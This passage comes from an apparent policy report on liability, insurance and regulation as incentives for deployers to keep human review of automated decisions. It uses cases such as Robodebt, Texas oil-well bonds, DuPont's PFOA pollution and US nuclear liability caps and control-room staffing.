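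The registration rate is not the same as q, because people who suffered more may have been more likely to register, and the government had already promised to refund the debts. The rate still shows that how much a deployer pays depends heavily on whether victims have to act. The government could refund the debts without waiting for claims because its records showed whom it had charged and how much they had paid. Those records could not show who had become ill or lost a home, so it was harder to compensate people for such losses without asking them to register, though the settlement offered A$1,750 without further proof to most people who had paid.

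### What carries over to private deployers

The Australian government could not go bankrupt over Robodebt, as the railway did after Lac-Mégantic. But taxpayers paid the compensation, not the officials who designed the scheme, and a different party was in power by the time of the second settlement. The department could not lose customers, since people who need welfare cannot get it from a competitor. It could also collect disputed debts without suing, by reducing benefits or taking tax refunds.

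Higher damages might have had little effect on the department. Officials were under pressure from ministers to find savings, and it is not clear that anyone weighed those savings against the possible cost of lawsuits. The problems were public by early 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years while ministers defended it. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services in 2023, complained that it had taken a legal-aid case and then a class action to stop it.

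Political accountability eventually produced evidence that the class action had not. Shorten's party promised a Royal Commission before it won the 2022 election, and it stood to gain from exposing its opponents' mistakes. A company's new managers seldom have as much to gain from a public inquiry into their predecessors.

The personal consequences for officials came late. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two of the six people the Royal Commission referred to it engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled another department in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The remaining four did not engage in corrupt conduct. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that they included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015. The National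 Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer anyone for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

Multiplied damages should affect a private company more than a government department, because a company is likely to respond more to money. But the company may be unable to pay them, since an award of 20 times the harm would reach the limit of its assets much sooner than ordinary damages would. Some companies can also prevent class actions. In the United States, many standard contracts require customers to take disputes to arbitration one at a time, which can bring q back down to its level for individual claims.

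The problem of small, scattered errors also applies to companies. An automated system that overcharges customers or wrongly closes their accounts can do great harm without giving any one person a reason to sue, especially if the company treats silence as agreement. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a legal framework for automated decisions in its services, with plain explanations, a clear route to review, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also suggested a body to audit the systems. Similar rules for companies would help victims discover errors, and an auditor could find a faulty calculation without waiting for a complaint.

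Automatic refunds would also work for companies that keep good billing records. A court or regulator could order such a company to repay every customer it had overcharged, which would bring q close to one for that part of the harm. Automatically compensating people whom an automated system had wrongly turned down for a job or a loan would be much harder, because the company's records would not show what they had lost.

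## Texas oil wells: what changed when operators had to carry financial cover

Most of the organizations described so far bore only part of the harm from their errors and took too little care. Their histories do not show what they would have done if they had borne more of it. A 2001 Texas law comes closer to testing this. It raised the share of the harm that thousands of small oil and gas operators could expect to pay for, but barely affected the largest operators. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) measures what changed afterward.

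An oil well that has stopped producing can leak oil, gas and salt water into the groundwater unless it is plugged. Texas makes this the operator's job, but plugging costs money and brings in no revenue. If the operator goes out of business first, the well is orphaned and the state pays to plug it. Many operators could not have paid much. By Boomhower's figures, a fifth of them took in less than about $27,000 a year, so they were even more clearly judgment-proof than the railway at Lac-Mégantic.

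### The bond requirement

A bond is a promise by a third party, usually an insurer, to pay the state up to a fixed amount if an operator does not plug its wells. The operator pays the insurer a yearly premium. Texas asked for bonds before 2001, but House Research Organization's *Continuing the Railroad Commission of Texas* (2001) lists several cheap alternatives. An operator with an acceptable environmental record could pay $100 a year instead. Others could pay 3 percent of the bond's value, which came to $750 for an operator with ten wells, or give the state a claim on their equipment. Operators who paid a flat fee lost nothing more if they abandoned a well.

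The 2001 law ended the equipment option, raised the fees to $1,000 and 12.5 percent, and abolished both from September 2004, according to a later summary by the Texas Legislature. Operators then needed a bond or a bank letter of credit for $25,000 if they had up to ten wells, $50,000 for up to 100, and $250,000 for more. Insurers based premiums on an operator's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). A careless operator therefore paid more every year, even without a serious accident.

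The rule's staggered start helped Boomhower isolate its effect. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil and gas regulator, had assigned the renewal months, and operators could not change them. During that year, some operators needed a bond while others, similar in output and number of leases, did not yet need one. Boomhower compared the output of the two groups. For other outcomes, he looked for a sudden change when the rule took effect and used Louisiana to check that the change was not industry-wide.

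### Fewer operators and fewer abandoned wells

Many small operators left the business. The table shows Boomhower's estimates of the share of established operators that left each year, with each year starting in March.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (bond rule arrives) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
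| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The theory of judgment-proof companies predicts this pattern. Large operators could already pay for their wells, so a bond changed little. Very small operators had been relying on bankruptcy to limit their costs, and some of their businesses were not worth running without that limit.

Among the smallest 80 percent of operators, output fell by about 5 percent once they had to post a bond. In the year the rule took effect, 15.6 percent of the leases held by the smallest 60 percent of operators were transferred to other operators, compared with 9 percent in the years before and after. Most of the transferred production went to larger companies with better environmental records.

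After the law passed, operators that left the industry abandoned about 0.025 wells for every lease they ran, down from about 0.08. The number of newly orphaned wells fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by about 23 percent, and the American Economic Association notes that the improvement came from small drillers, with no meaningful change among large ones. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by about 69 percent.

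The result for blowouts is the least certain. Blowouts are rare, and Boomhower could not reliably match many of them to particular companies, so he used statewide totals. Comparing Texas with Louisiana, he estimated that blowouts fell by 51 percent, with a margin of error from about 5 percent to nearly 100 percent. The fall in orphan wells is much more certain. It also appears in the comparison with Louisiana, and the other rules Texas changed at about that time were mostly procedural.

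These figures combine two effects. Some operators probably took more care, since a clean record now earned a lower premium. But the operators with the worst records also tended to leave the business, which would improve the averages even if the others changed nothing. How much each effect contributed makes little difference for groundwater, but it matters more for the argument that high stakes preserve human review, because that argument is about what a company does while it stays in business.

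### How much cover was enough

The bonds were small compared with the harm. Boomhower estimates, with many warnings about the assumptions, that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage on average. Nearly all of this comes from a roughly 3 percent chance that the well will contaminate a water source, a loss he values at about $4.3 million. A $25,000 bond spread over ten wells provides $2,500 per well.

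A bond this small could still work because plugging is cheap, and the decision rule requires only that an operator stand to lose more than the safeguard costs. Texas paid $4,000 to $5,000 to plug each abandoned well in 2001. An operator with one well and a $25,000 bond could no longer avoid that cost by walking away, because the state would claim it from the insurer, and the insurer would try to recover it from the operator. The same bond covered a little over half the cost of plugging ten wells, and a $50,000 bond covered only 10 to 12 percent of the cost of plugging 100.

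The cover Texas requires has since lost value because the amounts are fixed. They date from 1991, according to McFarland in *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, and prices have more than doubled since then. Meanwhile, by April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 orphan wells, 37 percent more than a year earlier (Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026)). About 159,000 more wells were inactive, and any of them could become an orphan if its operator failed (Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026)).

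Large companies can also avoid the liability by selling wells shortly before they have to plug them. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) find that American oil and gas wells change owners often, and that low-revenue wells are especially likely to go to low-revenue companies. Wells that are sold produce about as much afterwards as similar unsold wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. Texas has responded with new rules on plugging long-inactive wells, which the Railroad Commission must start enforcing in September 2027 (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

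The bond requirement also had drawbacks. In 2003, supporters of a bill to relax it argued that many small producers could not get a bond at a reasonable price, according to the House Research Organization. A defender of the requirement had said earlier, in Oil & Gas Journal's *TIPRO, TRC at odds over independents' bond requirements*, that a significant number of operators were managing to get one. These claims could both be true. An insurer that knows little about a small company may refuse to cover it or charge too much, so some of the operators that left may have been careful ones. Boomhower cautiously concludes that the lost production was expensive and that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit.

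### When parent companies gained protection

In Texas, liability became harder to escape and operators took more care. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied companies, most of them much larger, for which liability became easier to escape.

American law makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, and the average cleanup of a site on the national priority list costs $43 million. Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay if the subsidiary that ran the site could not. Some made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have controlled it. Others made it pay only in unusual cases, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent had to pay as an operator only if it had run the polluting facility itself.

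The ruling gave parent companies new protection in the regions where courts had been strict and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two sets of regions from 1994 to 2003, using the plants' reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They mainly compared plants that belonged to the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, which rules out many other explanations.

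Over the next five years, plants whose parent companies had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the others. For plants with publicly traded parents, the increase was about 17 percent. Plants without a parent company showed no increase, which is what we would expect if the ruling was the cause. The percentages are approximate because nearly 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution. However, the increase also appears among plants that were already polluting the ground before the ruling.

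Neither output nor employment at the plants changed noticeably, so higher production does not explain the increase in pollution. But the plants became 15 to 17 percent less likely to modify equipment or processes to reduce waste. The increase in pollution and the fall in these modifications were concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, where a parent was most likely to have to pay under the old rule, and among parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

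An increase of 5 to 9 percent is modest, partly because the ruling removed only one of several reasons to be careful. Subsidiaries still had to pay for cleanups as far as they could, and a separate law regulated how working plants disposed of waste. The study is still a warning about large companies that put risky AI systems into subsidiaries. The ruling gave the parent companies in the study more protection through subsidiaries they already had, and within a few years those subsidiaries were running their plants less carefully.

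### DuPont's decision in 1984

Neither study shows what managers were thinking. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) gives a better view of one such decision, at the chemical company DuPont, using internal documents that came out in later lawsuits. DuPont had plenty of money and an excellent reputation. From 1951 to 2013, its plant in West Virginia released PFOA, a toxic chemical used in making Teflon, into the air, ground and water.

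By 1984 DuPont's staff knew that PFOA was toxic, that it did not break down in the environment and that it built up in human blood. In 1981 the company had monitored seven babies of women who worked with the chemical, and two had birth defects in their eyes and nostrils. DuPont moved its female workers away from PFOA but did not alert the authorities. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from around the plant and found PFOA in it. Executives then met to decide whether to give up the chemical, keep using it but burn the waste, or continue as before. They chose to continue as before, and DuPont later more than doubled production.

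An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total at 1984 values. Shapira and Zingales estimate the harm to health at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearest and leaving out environmental damage. Even if the incinerator had prevented only a tenth of this harm, it would have been worth its cost to society.

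DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in settlements, fines and medical monitoring, mostly in 2005 and 2017. A company that earns 9.8 percent a year, the interest rate Shapira and Zingales use for 1984, needs to set aside only about $31 million to pay a $670 million settlement 33 years later. Together, the payments were worth about $100 million in 1984. Spending $18.8 million to avoid them made financial sense only if the chance of having to pay was at least 19 percent.

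The delay reduced DuPont's expected cost much as a cap would have, although no law limited what it owed. This effect depends heavily on interest rates. At a rate of 5 percent, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, and the incinerator would have been a good investment at a chance of less than 10 percent.

Shapira and Zingales think DuPont's managers would have put the chance below 19 percent. In 1991 the EPA briefly reduced penalties for chemical companies that reported risks they had kept to themselves, and it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. The case against DuPont also needed a lot of luck. A lawyer who usually defended chemical companies took the side of a local farming family. DuPont's own lawyers wrote frank emails without realizing that a court could order the company to hand them over. West Virginia had just begun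 to let people sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they became ill. The residents' lawyers used settlement money to pay for blood tests, which led to a study of 65,000 people. If each of these events had an even chance, the chance of all four was about 6 percent.

That calculation is weaker than it looks because it gives only the chance that DuPont would be caught in this particular way. Another lawyer, a government chemist or a whistleblower might have exposed the pollution, perhaps years earlier. No document records how likely the managers thought they were to be caught.

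DuPont may also have misjudged the danger, as Knight Capital did. The memo on the 1984 meeting records a consensus that low, long-term exposure was not a health hazard, although it left out important findings. Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that the documents do not clearly show a conscious decision to harm people. But DuPont did not try hard to find out. In 1991, when its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." A company that expects to pay for harm in full usually wants to know about it early, while it is still cheap to prevent, but for DuPont, finding out would have made it harder to deny responsibility later.

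### Whether reputation fills the gap

Defenders of the stakes argument can reply that courts are only one source of pressure. A company that poisons its neighbors or lets a machine make terrible decisions may also lose customers, staff and investors, possibly long before a court reaches a verdict.

How well this works depends on whom the company has hurt. Customers who have been cheated or injured have a reason to go elsewhere. But most of the people who drank DuPont's PFOA did not decide whether to buy Teflon, which the company sold to other businesses. Those buyers might have objected on moral grounds, but the Teflon they bought worked as well as before. Shapira and Zingales cite a survey of research by the finance scholar Jonathan Karpoff as evidence that companies do not suffer significant reputational losses when they pollute. They also cite more recent evidence of consumers turning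 against companies after pollution scandals, so the matter is not settled.

Concern for its reputation should have restrained DuPont, which people regarded as a responsible company and whose chief executives were well known for their views on protecting the environment. But by the time the news about PFOA came out, the managers from the 1980s had died or retired, or press reports did not mention them. The company had also limited what outsiders could learn by reporting the chemical to regulators under several names and numbering the copies of one internal memo so that it could collect and shred them.

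Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation works when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, dispersed and hard to prove. The cases in earlier sections fit this fairly well. Amazon's shoppers knew within minutes that they could not check out. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses rehabilitation may never learn whether more of it would have helped, and the employer that chose the insurer may never hear about the refusal.

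If DuPont's chance of exposure was 6.25 percent, the incinerator was worth buying only if exposure would cost the company about $300 million at 1984 values. Legal payments came to $100 million, so business lost through damage to its reputation would have had to account for the other $200 million. If that loss had come in 2005, it would have had to be about $1.4 billion. A company of DuPont's size could conceivably lose that much, but a manager in 1984 would have had to foresee the loss two decades ahead.

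Investors seem to have thought that legal protection was valuable. Akey and Appel found that the share prices of parent companies with many plants in the affected regions rose by about 1 percent, relative to other parent companies, in the days after the Supreme Court heard arguments in Bestfoods. If investors had expected polluters to suffer from damage to their reputations anyway, the ruling should have mattered less to them. The evidence is thin because share prices did not react when the Court announced its decision, though investors may have guessed the result by then.

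### From wells and waste to human review

These studies measure abandoned wells, pollution and the equipment that prevents it, but not whether anyone checks an automated decision. They make it much more credible that companies respond to how much of the harm they have to pay for, but the size of the response could be quite different for human review.

One detail in Akey and Appel's results is a reason for doubt. They looked separately at changes to equipment and processes and at changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping, maintenance schedules and procedures. Only the first kind fell after the ruling. Human review is an operating practice, so spending on it may respond less to liability than spending on an incinerator or a new valve. But better record keeping is often cheap, whereas a team of reviewers is a large annual expense that a company looking for savings would notice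 sooner.

Human review is also harder to inspect than a plugged well. An insurer covering AI deployers would need an equivalent of the Texas violation record, such as the number of serious errors that got past each company's reviewers. The errors that matter most are rare, so a company could go years without producing useful data on them.

The exits in Texas suggest that a small company required to carry financial cover for an AI system's errors might stop using the system or hand the work to a larger company, instead of hiring reviewers. That could benefit society if the company had been using the system only because others bore the risk, but it would be a loss if the company was careful and could not convince an insurer that it was.

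DuPont's refusal to fund a study points to a less obvious problem. A reviewer who corrects errors also creates a record of them, which people suing the company may be able to obtain. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier penalties can give companies more reason to suppress information. The multiplied damages that economists recommend when few victims claim would have this side effect. A deployer facing such damages might still want reviewers to catch mistakes but prefer that they not record how often the system made them. Courts could counter this by treating missing records as evidence of carelessness, so that a deployer would gain nothing by failing to keep them.

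## US nuclear power: capped liability with operators required by law

Nuclear power companies cannot buy enough insurance to cover the worst possible reactor accident, whereas a small Texas oil company could buy a bond for at least part of the cost of plugging its wells. Few power companies could pay for such an accident themselves. Since 1957 the United States has capped reactor owners' liability for accidents. It also requires them to keep licensed operators on duty, so the size of the control-room crew does not depend only on what an accident would cost the owner.

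Automatic systems can shut down a reactor without human help, and much of an operator's work is watching the plant and stepping in when something goes wrong. This work resembles human review, although operators do not approve each automatic action in advance.

### How the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to encourage private companies to build reactors. Owners accept all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, and after a severe release of radiation they must give up most of their legal defenses. In return, the law limits how much they pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the stages of payment.

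The first stage is ordinary insurance. Each site must carry the most liability cover that private insurers will sell, currently $500 million. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the excess equally, whichever reactor had the accident. Their payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident. Owners pay up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5 percent surcharge. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so paying the full amount could take nearly seven years.

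| Part of the damage | Who pays | Most available |
|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Next part | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, equally | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress acts | No fixed amount |

If damages exceed the cap, the Act sets out a procedure for Congress to consider more compensation but does not specify a source of funding. The NRC can add new reactors to the scheme until the end of 2065, and reactors already in it stay covered for as long as they operate.

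No American accident has yet reached the second stage. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. According to the NRC, the insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families returned what they had not spent. The Price-Anderson Act makes payment easier to obtain but limits the total. Its supporters point out that victims might wait much longer for money under ordinary accident law.

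The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan shows how far damage could exceed that limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damage to the public exceeded $90 billion. Three reactors released radiation. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because the owners would pay into the pool once for each of the three reactors. They and their insurers would cover little more than half of the damage. If a single reactor did the same damage, they would cover less than a fifth.

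Abolishing the cap would not make owners pay the full cost of an accident. Japanese law placed no limit on the liability of Fukushima's operator, but the company still needed government money to compensate the victims. Without Price-Anderson, an American owner could pay only what its assets and insurance covered, which might be less than the $16.3 billion available under the Act.

The pool also gives a reactor's owner little extra reason to prevent an accident. An owner with one reactor would pay at most $165.9 million, about 1 percent of the total, and would owe the same if the accident happened at a reactor on the other side of the country. The owner would lose far more from the damage to its own plant. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island never ran again, and losing a modern plant could cost billions of dollars in equipment and future sales. Insurance covers part of this loss, since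 the NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property coverage for stabilizing and cleaning up a damaged reactor.

### Estimates of the subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not have to insure against damage above it. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put its value at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that calculation in 1998, which reduced the figure to about $2.3 million. The US Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

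The cap's value to the industry is hard to estimate, mainly because nobody knows the chance of an accident much larger than any the country has had. Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion above today's cap. If the chance of this is one in a million per year, the cap is worth $74,000 a year per reactor. At one in 100,000 it is worth $740,000, and at one in 10,000, $7.4 million. Insurance premiums are only a limited guide to this chance, because they cover the first $500 million of damage, and most of the accidents that concern insurers are much smaller than Fukushima.

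The historical record does not give a reliable accident rate either. The world's power reactors have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years and had two accidents on this scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That suggests a rate near one per 10,000 years of reactor operation, but two accidents are a tiny sample, and American power companies never used Chernobyl's design.

A subsidy of $600,000 would hardly affect the decision to build a plant that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity a year. It could matter more to a decision about staffing, since it is closer to the annual cost of two or three operators. The subsidy figure also understates the cost that one owner can shift to others, because the estimates count only the damage above the cap. If a reactor fails, its owner's insurers and the owners of other reactors also pay for most of the damage below the cap.

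### Why owners watch one another

The pool gives owners a financial interest in one another's safety. Suppose each of the 95 reactors has a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that exhausts the pool. An owner with one reactor would pay an average of about $158,000 a year in retrospective premiums. Less than $2,000 of this comes from the risk at its own reactor, and the rest comes from the risk at the other 94.

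But no single owner has much reason to inspect a neighbor. Halving the risk at one other reactor would save that owner about $800 a year and all the owners together about $79,000. Halving the risk at every reactor would save them $7.5 million a year, so it makes sense for the owners to pay for monitoring jointly.

Nuclear operators review one another's plants mainly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979, months after Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other power companies. The team watches the crews at work and compares the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then gives the plant a confidential grade and discusses the results with the heads of the member companies, so a chief executive whose plant gets a poor grade has to face peers who know about it.

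The industry's insurer adds a financial penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is currently the only company that provides the property insurance the NRC requires. It is a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so one company's accident uses up money that belongs partly to the others. The mutual considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, according to the 2011 report of the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. A careless owner can therefore pay more every year, as it could under the Texas bond rule, whereas the retrospective premiums are the same for careful and careless owners.

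But shared liability is unlikely to be the main reason for this cooperation. When the industry founded INPO, an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor after someone else's accident. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), puts more weight on the fear that another serious accident anywhere would turn the public and the government against every plant. This later happened in Japan, which shut down all of its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, including those of companies not involved in the accident.

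Peer pressure also had limits. INPO had repeatedly criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but the problems continued. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's directors for changes, and its top executives left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power to close a plant.

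The arrangement may be hard to reproduce. Most nuclear companies in the 1980s sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. The Deepwater Horizon commission warned that oil companies, which compete directly, might be more reluctant to share. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, nevertheless favors a specialized insurer for leading AI developers, ideally one that is also a mutual.

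### Licensed operators in the control room

Federal rules set the minimum number of operators. NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2024) traces the current minimums to a 1983 rule that followed the Three Mile Island accident. Before the accident, a plant needed only one licensed operator at the controls while the reactor was running, and a senior operator at the site or on call. The 1983 rule requires at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift at a site with one running reactor. The NRC's review standards for conventional plants call for enough licensed staff to fill five rotating shifts, so such a site needs at least 20 licensed staff.

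Without the rule, an owner might choose a smaller crew. Suppose halving the crew would save $2.5 million a year, and a meltdown would cost the public $90 billion and the owner $5 billion in uninsured losses, plus its retrospective premium. The owner would keep the full crew only if the extra operators lowered the annual chance of a meltdown by at least one in about 2,000. Keeping them would benefit society if they lowered it by more than one in 38,000. These figures are invented, but real owners also have much less to lose than the public in the worst accidents. The rule, like Canada's minimum for train crews, applies regardless of how much the owner has to lose.

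Adding people does not by itself make a plant safer. At Three Mile Island the automatic systems started emergency cooling, and the operators cut it back because their instruments misled them about how much water was in the reactor. The NRC therefore combined larger crews with changes in training and control-room design. It also required a shift technical advisor, an engineer who helps the crew work out what is happening in an emergency. The NRC intended these measures to help operators catch a larger share of errors and to make them less likely to add their own.

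### The 2026 rules for advanced reactors

The NRC's Part 53 rules, an optional alternative to its existing licensing rules, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. They set no fixed number of operators for a new plant. The company proposes a staffing plan, supports it with an analysis of what people at the plant must do, and needs the NRC's approval before it can operate. Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) then requires the company to maintain the approved staffing.

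The NRC's reason is that the old minimums are based on a large conventional reactor. They could require too many people at a plant that cools itself without pumps or electricity, or too few at a plant with unfamiliar demands. In its reply to public comments, the NRC (2026) said it expects many designers to limit the role of operators by relying on physical features that work without human action.

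Plants that depend least on human action for safety can qualify as "self-reliant." *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2026) requires the company to show that the plant can handle the accidents in its safety analysis without human action, and that plausible human mistakes cannot disable the features that protect it. Operators at these plants do not apply for individual licenses or meet the usual medical requirements, but they must still pass an examination. The NRC estimated that this would save about $2 million per facility.

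The NRC's test is whether safety depends on the operator, not how automated the plant is. This is sensible, because if a reactor cools itself whatever anyone does, an operator has few serious errors to catch, and a large crew would be worth little even to society. But this reasoning depends on the company's analysis being right, and designers have little operating experience to check it against.

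NRC's *Part 53* also lists operations and maintenance from remote facilities among the rule's main features. One person can hold a license for several comparable reactors that the same company runs, even if they are in different places. The crew must have access to engineering advice, but the engineer does not have to be on shift. A plant may adjust its output automatically to meet demand, and an automatic system can refuse an unsafe request in place of an operator.

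The rule's section on *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (2026) still requires self-reliant plants to have enough staff to monitor fueled reactors continually. Licensed operators at every Part 53 plant must be able to start an immediate shutdown from wherever they work. The draft did not guarantee this ability at plants that depend on their operators, and the NRC added it after a commenter pointed out the gap.

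In its other replies, the NRC refused some requests for looser rules. It did drop a requirement to specify the number of support staff after the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, called it excessive. But it kept the requirement for an engineer or scientist with a degree or a professional engineering license, and refused to let companies certify their own operators. It also rejected a proposal to list digital software and controls among the accepted ways of showing that a plant is self-reliant, saying this would not meet the rule's aim of robust protection against human error.

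### Smaller reactors and weaker liability

Some of the reactors most likely to need fewer operators will also have less liability. Reactors below 100 megawatts, about a tenth the size of a typical large one, do not pay into the pool. Each needs between $4.5 million and $74 million of liability insurance, depending on its capacity and the nearby population, according to the Congressional Research Service. The federal government pays for further damage up to a total of $560 million. X-energy's 80-megawatt reactor design planned for Texas, which appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), would fall below the threshold.

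Somewhat larger reactors get a discount. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one reactor in the pool, so its owner would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, instead of nearly $1 billion.

A small reactor contains less radioactive material and may well do less harm, so lower insurance is not necessarily a mistake. But an owner outside the pool owes no retrospective premium if another plant has an accident, and so has less reason to care how safely others run their plants. Safety therefore depends more on the approved staffing plan.

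### Whether a regulator can replace the incentive

Control-room staffing is unusually easy to regulate because a rule can set a minimum crew and an inspector can count the people in the room. But a count would not have caught the operators who slept on duty at Peach Bottom. Catching them requires inspectors who visit at odd hours and staff who are willing to report a problem. Remote operation will make such lapses harder to catch, especially if one person watches several plants.

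The NRC also needs more judgment to review a custom staffing plan than to enforce a fixed number. It must decide whether a company's analysis has missed something, and the company usually knows the design better. Unlike Knight Capital's compliance staff, the NRC is outside the company and has its own experts, which is an advantage if it keeps enough of them and gives them enough time.

The regulator must also resist pressure from plant owners, who have much more reason to lobby than the people they might harm. Owners see the cost of their operators in every annual budget, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster is spread over many people who will never know one was avoided.

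After Fukushima, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for floods and earthquakes beyond those they were designed for, and required stronger vents on some reactors. But in 2015 the commissioners decided not to require filters on those vents, a requirement the industry had opposed because of its cost. In 2019 they dropped draft requirements for regular drills and for emergency equipment that could withstand newly estimated floods and earthquakes. The majority said these requirements failed the NRC's cost-benefit test.

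That test is legitimate in principle. It applies to safety measures beyond the "adequate protection" that the law always requires, and it compares their cost with their benefit to society, much as the decision rule does. But for rare disasters the answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows well, so pressure can influence the result.

The pressure has since become more direct. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to overhaul its rules, a change that K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls a "wholesale revision." According to the Congressional Research Service, critics at a January 2026 congressional hearing objected that the administration had removed a Democratic commissioner without cause and now required the White House budget office to approve all NRC rules. Supporters said the reforms removed needless obstacles, in line with a 2024 law that required the NRC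 to license plants more efficiently. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping its long-standing requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable and relying on specific limits instead.

Congress ordered a framework for advanced reactors in 2019, and the NRC had already proposed flexible staffing by October 2024, so the new staffing rules should not be attributed to this campaign. Plants licensed under the older rules still have to meet the 1983 minimums unless the NRC grants an exemption. But if the NRC approved too small a crew, the owner would have little reason to add operators because its liability is capped. The cap will remain available to new reactors until 2065, whatever happens to the staffing rules.

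## AI exclusions in business insurance since 2025

Most companies that use AI do not have to carry insurance for the harm it may do, unlike the owners of American reactors. But many had some cover because their general business policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Lawyers call this "silent AI", and insurers are now ending it (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). How that will affect human review depends partly on how insurance affects a deployer's reasons for keeping it.

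### How insurance changes the value of review

Insurance can weaken the deployer's motive for human review through moral hazard. But an insurer that can see whether the deployer keeps reviewers can restore that motive by offering a lower premium for keeping them or making them a condition of cover.

In the earlier example, review costs $2 per decision, there is one serious error per million decisions, each error does $10 million of harm, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors. Here, the deployer owes damages for all of the harm and has no other losses. If it can pay and has no insurance, review saves it $8 per decision, so it keeps its reviewers. If it buys full cover at a flat premium, review saves it nothing, because the insurer pays for every error and charges the same either way. An insurer that expects the deployer to drop review will charge about $10 per decision, the average cost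 of errors without review. The deployer then pays $10, although review and the errors it misses would have cost only $4 together. It would be better off if it could prove to the insurer that it kept its reviewers.

Ignoring its other costs, an insurer that can observe review could charge $10 without it and $2 with it. Any discount above $2 per reviewed decision, or 20 percent of the premium, is enough to preserve review. As AI improves, the discount has to be a larger share of the premium. At half an error per million, the premium without review is only $5, so the discount has to exceed 40 percent, and a modest reduction for good AI governance might not be enough.

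The table shows what the $2 review is worth to the deployer at the original error rate.

| Deployer's assets | No insurance | Full cover, flat premium | Full cover, premium reflects review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | $8.00 | $0 | $8.00 |
| $1 million | $0.80 | $0 | $8.00 |

Besides offsetting the moral hazard it creates, insurance can make a company with few assets act as though it could pay for the whole harm. But such a company has little reason to buy the policy, since even with review it would spend $4 per decision to avoid an average loss of $1. Usually it buys insurance only if the law requires it or a customer refuses to deal with uninsured suppliers.

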